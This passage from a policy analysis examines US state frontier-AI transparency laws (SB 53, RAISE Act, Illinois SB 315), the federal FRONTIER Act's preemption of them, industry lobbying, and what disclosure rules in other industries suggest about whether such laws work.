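Illinois's version goes further because a developer that follows an approved federal regime counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The legislature protected the audit requirement by accepting only a federal regime that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Those federal audits must also cover incident reporting, which the state's audit does not clearly do.

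Under these clauses, a federal rule can replace a state rule without lowering the standard, at least if the agencies apply "substantially equivalent" honestly. Congress, however, can preempt a state rule without comparing it to a federal one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft appeared within weeks of the Illinois bill's passage (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026) and would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed California's law on training data summaries and part of its watermarking law among those affected.

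The Institute for Law & AI called this draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

#### Stronger duties than any state's

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), went well beyond SB 53. It would make stolen model weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. Federal officials would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit like Illinois's.

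The bill also defines large developers differently, as companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in such spending would have to write a framework under this bill but not under SB 53.

The very largest developers would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate, which Orrin's auditor in Illinois would not have to do. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure, and a company could argue that the benefits of a popular model are enormous.

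The verifier would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether its response was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No state official has that power under the three transparency laws.

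Penalties would also be heavier. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million.

#### The price in state law

In return, the July text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The July text was narrower than the June draft and would probably have spared California's training-data and watermarking laws, which do not concern catastrophic risk.

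The meaning of "new" could be disputed. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and that the bill would stop only later additions. Companies would point to the summary, which names SB 53. Even on California's reading, the bill would have prevented the state from adding to its law's present requirements.

The July bill's ban would also have protected anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever the model's size, while its federal duties would have applied only above 10^26 operations. A state could not have required a safety disclosure from the developer of a smaller, specialized model, even though the bill set no federal duties for such models. Newsom had accused SB 1047 of overlooking these models.

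Some state powers would have survived. The bill preserved laws of general application, so Bonta could have continued to sue OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. It did not list whistleblower protection among the areas closed to states, so California could probably have kept protecting employees who report catastrophic dangers. But protecting employees who report breaches of SB 53 would have meant little if the law's main duties were gone. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the federal rules that would have replaced those duties.

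#### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the bill because it offered uniform standards, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The argument has some force when states set conflicting technical rules, since a company may be unable to meet all of them.

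It has less force against these laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast, but those totals include laws on every AI subject. The three frontier laws share most of their text, and a company can meet all of them by writing one detailed framework, reporting within the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor.

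CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws in general, it is of little use for judging what companies spend on publishing a safety framework.

A uniform national law could set duties stricter than any state's, as the July bill largely did. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws. Either federal proposal could give the public more protection on the day it took effect than SB 53 does now.

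But such protection would depend on one set of officials. If the Commerce Department wrote weak framework requirements and issued no emergency orders, the public could get less protection than the bill appears to promise, and states could not fill the gap. The department could also raise the coverage thresholds by rule, which would exempt more companies. A weak federal regulator would matter less under a federal floor, because states could set stricter rules.

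#### A change of direction in November

On 19 November Trahan's office published a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast calls this a setback for the industry, which will also face a Democratic majority in the new House. The sponsors have not released the full text.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July version went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had moved no further by September. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

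SB 53 has survived federal action so far, and the most recent change to the leading House bill favors the states. The premise is less secure for the future, because a later Congress could restore the July clause with a few words. Even under the bill's current wording, courts would face the hard question of how to decide whether a state law is "more protective". New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident but does not count a loss of control as an incident unless someone is hurt. If the federal rule counted every loss of control but allowed 15 days, each law would be stricter in one respect, and New York might have to go to court to keep its deadline.

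## The argument that the laws legitimize weak self-regulation

Some critics doubt that the transparency laws would be worth much even if Congress left them alone. They say that states took rules the companies had written for themselves and gave them the authority of law. The argument has four premises:

1. The regulated companies shaped the rules.
2. Disclosure changes little when the law sets no standard to meet.
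3. Complying with the law makes companies look safer than they are.
4. A weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one.

The claim about disclosure matters most. If publishing and following a framework makes companies much more careful, the lobbying did less damage than critics fear, and the public has good reason to trust a company that complies.

### Who lobbied for what

Most of the large developers opposed SB 53. Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lobbied against it, warning of duplicate reporting and less innovation. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly. The San Francisco Public Press found in state records that Anthropic also spent $200,000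 lobbying to influence the text.

Legislators weakened the bill in its last weeks by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, deleting a requirement for third-party audits, and limiting the reporting of stolen model weights to thefts that cause death or injury. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

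The companies did not get everything they wanted. Late amendments also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and added the duty to comply with a published framework. The final law grants OpenAI's request only narrowly, by letting companies follow an equivalent federal rule when reporting incidents.

In New York, technology investors ran a larger and more public campaign. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political committee. The committee campaigned for three months to change the RAISE Act and attacked Assembly member Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and texted New Yorkers that the act would destroy jobs. An investor who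 backed Leading the Future helped Governor Hochul raise campaign money in San Francisco.

The act's supporters organized too. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in favor, and polls put public support at 84%. Hochul's office still wanted New York to copy California's law, and Senator Andrew Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors could not persuade her office otherwise. He added that the negotiators had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists.

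This is good evidence that industry influenced New York's law, although Hochul may also have had her own reasons for wanting two large states to have the same rules. The evidence for California is thinner. The bill became weaker while companies took part in the discussions, but nobody has said publicly who asked for which change.

### What a company's support proves

A company's endorsement doesn't reliably show that a law is weak, though critics sometimes treat it that way. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and then endorsed a stricter law, Illinois's SB 315, which has SB 53's main duties plus a yearly audit.

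A company that already publishes a framework has an ordinary reason to want its rivals to do the same, since they would otherwise save money by being less careful. Brookings calls this effect "leveling the playing field". The public also benefits if the law reaches a company that had disclosed little. Tran gives the example of xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

Trade groups also fought these laws after legislators had weakened them. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, opposed the final version of SB 53, according to CPO Magazine. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that the Chamber joined the trade groups NetChoice and CCIA in opposing Illinois's SB 315. Andreessen Horowitz did not have a single position. Its partner Martin Casado praised SB 53 as more balanced than SB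 1047, while groups that the firm supported campaigned against New York's act.

Industry opposition does not prove that a law is strong, either. A trade group may fight a mild rule to discourage legislators from trying a harsher one. Comparing the bill's text before and after the lobbying is more informative, and the changes to SB 53 weakened it much more than they strengthened it.

#### Whether the rules protect incumbents

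A related complaint is that large companies welcome regulation because smaller ones cannot afford it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said the cost could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that OpenAI had made much the same point a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. Kimura added that the protections might be needed anyway.

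SB 53 in its present form does little to protect large developers from smaller competitors, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to write a framework. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest just above that threshold. If writing and following a framework cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.02% for one with $25 billion.

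OpenAI's proposals would cost far more. The company said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because stricter rules cost more, they strengthen the concern about incumbents, which makes that concern hard to reconcile with the complaint that SB 53 requires too little.

### What disclosure changed in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence on whether such laws work comes from older ones. Researchers have studied several that made companies publish information or write their own safety plans.

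#### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but few diners knew the results.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants and found that the grade cards raised scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterward, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B.

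They also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. To separate the effect of the cards from other changes, they used two comparisons, which amount roughly to this calculation:

Effect of the cards = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California)

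If foodborne illness fell by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% elsewhere, while other digestive illness fell by 2% in both places, the estimated effect would be a fall of 20 percentage points. The second bracket is there to remove anything that changed hospital admissions in Los Angeles generally, such as the closure of a hospital.

The illness finding became a standard argument for restaurant grading around the world, but it was wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the cards. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they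 found nearly the same "effect". With better comparisons, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out the possibility that inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Without the evidence on illness, some of that rise may have been due to leniency.

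Disclosure by AI developers can likewise change a published measure without changing the danger. A developer's test results could improve because its model is safer or because it chose easier tests.

#### Data-breach notices

In the 2000s, American states began requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their personal data. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that embarrassment would make companies improve their security.

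Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. Because states passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

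That is a real but small effect. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts whose cause was known, so a 6.1% cut in breach-related thefts would be about 2% of the total. The estimate is also fragile. A draft of the study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2008), found no statistically significant effect, and a later working version put the figure at 5.7%. Many victims never file complaints, and breach notices might prompt more of them to do so, which would hide part of the laws' benefit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

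Breach notification laws also differ from one another. Some require notice to regulators as well as customers, some let victims sue, and they set different thresholds for how likely harm must be before notice is required. Public Citizen reproduces a summary by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who objects that other scholars usually treat these laws as doing only one thing.

Romanosky and colleagues could not rely on breach counts alone, because the disclosure laws brought to light breaches that companies would otherwise have kept quiet. California's yearly incident summaries will have the same problem, since a rise in reports could mean either that more accidents happened or that companies were more open about them.

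#### Plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 most closely resembles the type of law that Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call "management-based" in *Management-Based Regulation*. The government requires companies to plan for a public goal, such as clean food or fewer chemical accidents, but leaves most of the plan's content to them. This approach makes most sense when officials cannot cheaply measure the result they want and when companies or their technologies vary too much for one technical rule.

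Frontier AI fits both conditions. Officials cannot measure how close a company came to a catastrophe that never happened, and a detailed rule about training methods could be out of date within months. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based regulation for AI because fixed barriers are unrealistic for it. AEI defends mandated transparency on similar grounds. Starting with companies' own plans is therefore easier to defend than the critics suggest.

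There is also evidence that such laws can work. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted similar laws for toxic chemicals, requiring manufacturers to review their processes and set their own goals and procedures. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants and found that those covered by the laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs could affect releases.

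Massachusetts' version was in some ways weaker than SB 53, because companies did not have to follow their plans and the public could not read them. If laws like that reduced pollution, the claim that nothing changes unless the law sets a standard is too strong.

However, the figures come from the plants themselves, which had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. A plant that fell just below that amount could stop reporting and appear to have eliminated its releases. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller 2004), a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, estimates that this accounts for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) concludes that these laws deserve more use but are probably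 not reliable enough to be the "mainstay" of environmental protection.

#### Food-safety plans that fell short

Federal food regulators had a worse experience. In the late 1990s they began requiring meat, poultry and seafood processors to identify where contamination could enter their production lines, set limits at those points and keep records. Three years later, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Inspectors visited each processor only once a year, and about half the time the line they had chosen to check was not running.

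Meat and poultry plants had federal inspectors on site, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies had little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector was unlikely to notice, especially if it was expensive to fix.

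Even so, food may have become safer. Salmonella in the meat that inspectors sampled fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of that fall the plans caused. But legally requiring companies to write plans clearly did not, by itself, improve the plans.

Disclosure can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that published report cards for heart surgery left the public worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A developer could similarly make its release reports look better by avoiding the tests most likely to give alarming results.

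### Which conditions for success SB 53 meets

These programs worked best when people could compare companies, someone could act on the comparison, and someone other than the company checked the information. They also worked better when improving saved the company money or won it customers.

| Program | Easy to compare companies? | Who can act on the information | Outside check | Measured result |
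|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, by letter | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores and a sales advantage for an A; no reliable effect on illness |
| Data-breach notices | Partly | Customers whose data leaked | Varies by state | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |
| Toxic-chemical plans | Yes, by pounds released | Plant managers, neighbors and regulators | State-authorized planner in Massachusetts | Larger falls in reported releases |
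| Food-safety plans | No | Inspectors | Federal inspectors, with limited capacity | Widespread violations, but less salmonella |
| SB 53 | No | Attorney general, watchdogs, business customers | None required | Too early to measure |

#### Comparing developers

Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, so a reader cannot easily tell which of two frameworks is stricter. The Future of Life Institute's grades help somewhat with this comparison, but they depend on experts' judgment about documents that cover different things.

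A common measure could make outside pressure much more effective. In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke credit the federal Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical releases, with cutting listed releases by 45% between 1988 and 1995 by mobilizing public pressure against the worst polluters. Their estimate has no control group, and the reporting thresholds may exaggerate the fall. Still, the register gave campaigners a number they could use. Figures on outside testers' time with each model would have given AI campaigners one too, but legislators cut them from SB 53.

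#### Acting on the information

Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, but choosing a different chatbot does not protect anyone from an engineered virus. Businesses are the customers most likely to act on a framework, and Brookings expects safety reports to become a normal part of purchasing, fundraising and acquisitions. These buyers may care more about lawsuits and data leaks than about catastrophes.

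SB 53 does let the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. But incident reports are confidential, so they are less useful to the public than breach notices. If they were public, a company could learn how a rival's model had escaped and check its own systems for the same flaw.

#### Checking the information, and wanting to improve

SB 53 requires no outside check, whereas Massachusetts required a state-authorized planner to certify each plant's plan. Illinois's audits will partly provide an outside check starting in 2028. But the food-safety record suggests that auditors who check only whether a company follows its plan will miss weaknesses in the plan itself.

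AI companies also have weaker incentives than the companies in the pollution cases. A factory that uses less of a chemical usually spends less on buying it and disposing of the waste, so writing a plan may reveal savings. An extra safety test for an AI model usually costs money and delays the release. The test can still pay for itself by preventing an embarrassing breach, but a company racing its competitors may give little weight to that benefit.

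The research therefore supports a limited version of the critics' claim. SB 53 will probably make companies somewhat more careful to follow the frameworks they publish, because breaking a promise now has legal consequences. The evidence from other industries does not suggest that the law will make companies promise much more unless outsiders can compare and check their frameworks.

### When compliance becomes reassurance

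The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies can obey a law in form while changing little in practice. Her main subject was American employers' response to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to prevent it. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. Some of these helped, but others were largely symbolic. Over time, judges came to accept the existence of such measures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking how well they worked, so employers in effect helped decide what the law required.

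SB 53 is more exposed to this problem in one way, because it does not ban dangerous releases. An employee could always argue that discrimination had happened despite the employer's policy, because discrimination itself was illegal. Under SB 53, a company can fully comply by following a poor framework. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies under any such law may "simply go through the motions" if they have no other reason to care about its purpose.

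Stanford Law School's gap analysis identifies a similar weakness. It gives SB 53 only a partial rating even on transparency, one of the law's best categories. It finds that the law produces plenty of disclosure but has no way to verify that readers understand it. This is a useful criticism of the law's text, but comparing a statute with a list of principles cannot show that anyone has been misled.

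Politicians have given people some reason to expect more than the laws provide. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors announced "nation-leading protections from AI's risks" and did not mention that they had agreed to remove the bill's ban on dangerous releases. Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" in January 2026. A voter who heard only those statements could easily believe the two states had limited what companies may release.

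The laws have not reassured the people who watch them most closely. In 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, California's attorney general sued the company under older laws, and Newsom's own office recommended standards set by the state. But the process Edelman described took decades and worked through judges who saw the same kinds of policy in case after case. A similar risk would arise if juries in negligence cases began to treat a published framework as proof of reasonable care.

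SB 53 partly guards against this. It leaves other laws in force, and its ban on misleading statements would probably cover a developer that told customers California had approved its safety measures. Neither provision helps when a company truthfully says it complies with the law and lets customers assume that the state has approved its measures.

### Whether a weak law displaces a stronger one

A weak law could prevent a strong one in several ways. Legislators may turn to other subjects once they can claim success, campaigners may find it harder to raise money, and companies can ask for time to see whether the existing law works.

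Massachusetts' chemical law began as a substitute of this kind. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) traces the law to public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn. By the late 1980s an environmental group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. To avoid the bans, industry negotiated with the group, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed the planning law. The milder law did displace the stronger one, but nobody knows how well the bans would have worked, and Bennear's results suggest that laws of this kind did some good.

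#### What was politically available

Stanford Law School describes SB 1047's stronger provisions as "politically rejected". The governor vetoed the bill, but majorities in both houses had voted for it. A survey by the advocacy group TechEquity found that 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws.

SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. A majority is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so a version with higher fines or an audit could have lost some supporters and still passed. Whether Newsom would have signed that version is unknown. His office took part in the discussions, but nobody has disclosed which provisions it opposed.

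New York came even closer to keeping a stronger law, because the original RAISE Act would have stayed in force if the legislature had not passed the amendment. But legislators had agreed with Hochul to pass it, and breaking that agreement would have given her little reason to trust them on the next bill. They could realistically have refused her terms only in December 2025, when doing so would probably have led to a veto.

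These facts suggest that California gave up some provisions it might have kept, such as the higher fine, while New York probably could not have kept its release ban under Hochul. In both states, a weaker law replaced a stronger proposal, but the governors' earlier resistance helps explain why.

#### What happened afterward

Efforts to pass stronger laws increased after the governors signed these, which is evidence against the claim that weak laws use up political will. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press in January 2026 that he was "not satisfied that this is the end of the conversation". In May, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment, he introduced his bill for minimum safety standards. By December, Newsom's office and several California senators had also proposed stronger rules.

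The Hugging Face breach in July makes this evidence harder to interpret, because a shocking event can revive interest in regulation even after a weak law has reduced it. Gounardes's bill predates the breach, so the breach cannot explain it. Still, neither California nor New York had strengthened its law by 6 December.

Illinois offers some support for the critics. It had no frontier AI law when its legislators added an audit requirement, while California and New York already had laws and did not add one. But one state is weak evidence, especially since Illinois copied most of its text from California. The New Republic reported that similar bills were moving through the Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures, so the lack of an earlier law was evidently not enough to produce a stronger one.

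On this record, the lighter laws replaced stronger bills at signing but did not stop legislators from trying again. The displacement argument would be much stronger if the 2027 proposals failed because legislators said SB 53 was enough.

### The case that even these duties go too far

Other critics think states should not have passed these laws at all. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance costs. SB 53 addresses the first concern by letting companies redact such material. The cost is probably modest for companies that were already publishing similar documents. It would be higher for a company that had to create a safety team to comply, though the law would also change that company's practices the most.

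Much of the opposition is about who should regulate. American Innovators Network's *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* argues that companies build models in California for use in Texas hospitals and New York banks, so separate state rules will slow innovation without making people much safer. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China. These are arguments for a national law, and they do not show that a national requirement to publish a safety framework would be a mistake.

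a16z, the policy newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, adds a constitutional argument, that the Commerce Clause gives Congress, not the states, the power to regulate trade across state lines. Courts do strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. But states may regulate products that come from outside. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, although most of the pork it affected came from other states. SB 53 applies the same duties to developers wherever they are based, which makes it easier to defend.

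The argument that regulation is premature is more serious. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, so a legislature could easily require the wrong ones. This is a good reason for caution about detailed safety standards, but SB 53 does not prescribe any. Trade groups in Illinois made a similar argument against audits, saying there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework and that auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

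Together, the two groups' criticisms make a published framework seem inadequate if AI could cause a catastrophe and pointless if it could not. The law professor Fred Cate posed the same dilemma about data-breach notices, in a passage that Romanosky and colleagues quote. He argued that a notice is too little if breaches hurt people and an unnecessary expense if they do not.

Supporters of SB 53 answer that nobody yet knows how large the danger is. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, calls its transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" that can help legislators decide what to do next. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure. But disclosure will help only if the reports contain enough detail to change a skeptic's mind in either direction, and SB 53 leaves most of that detail to the companies.
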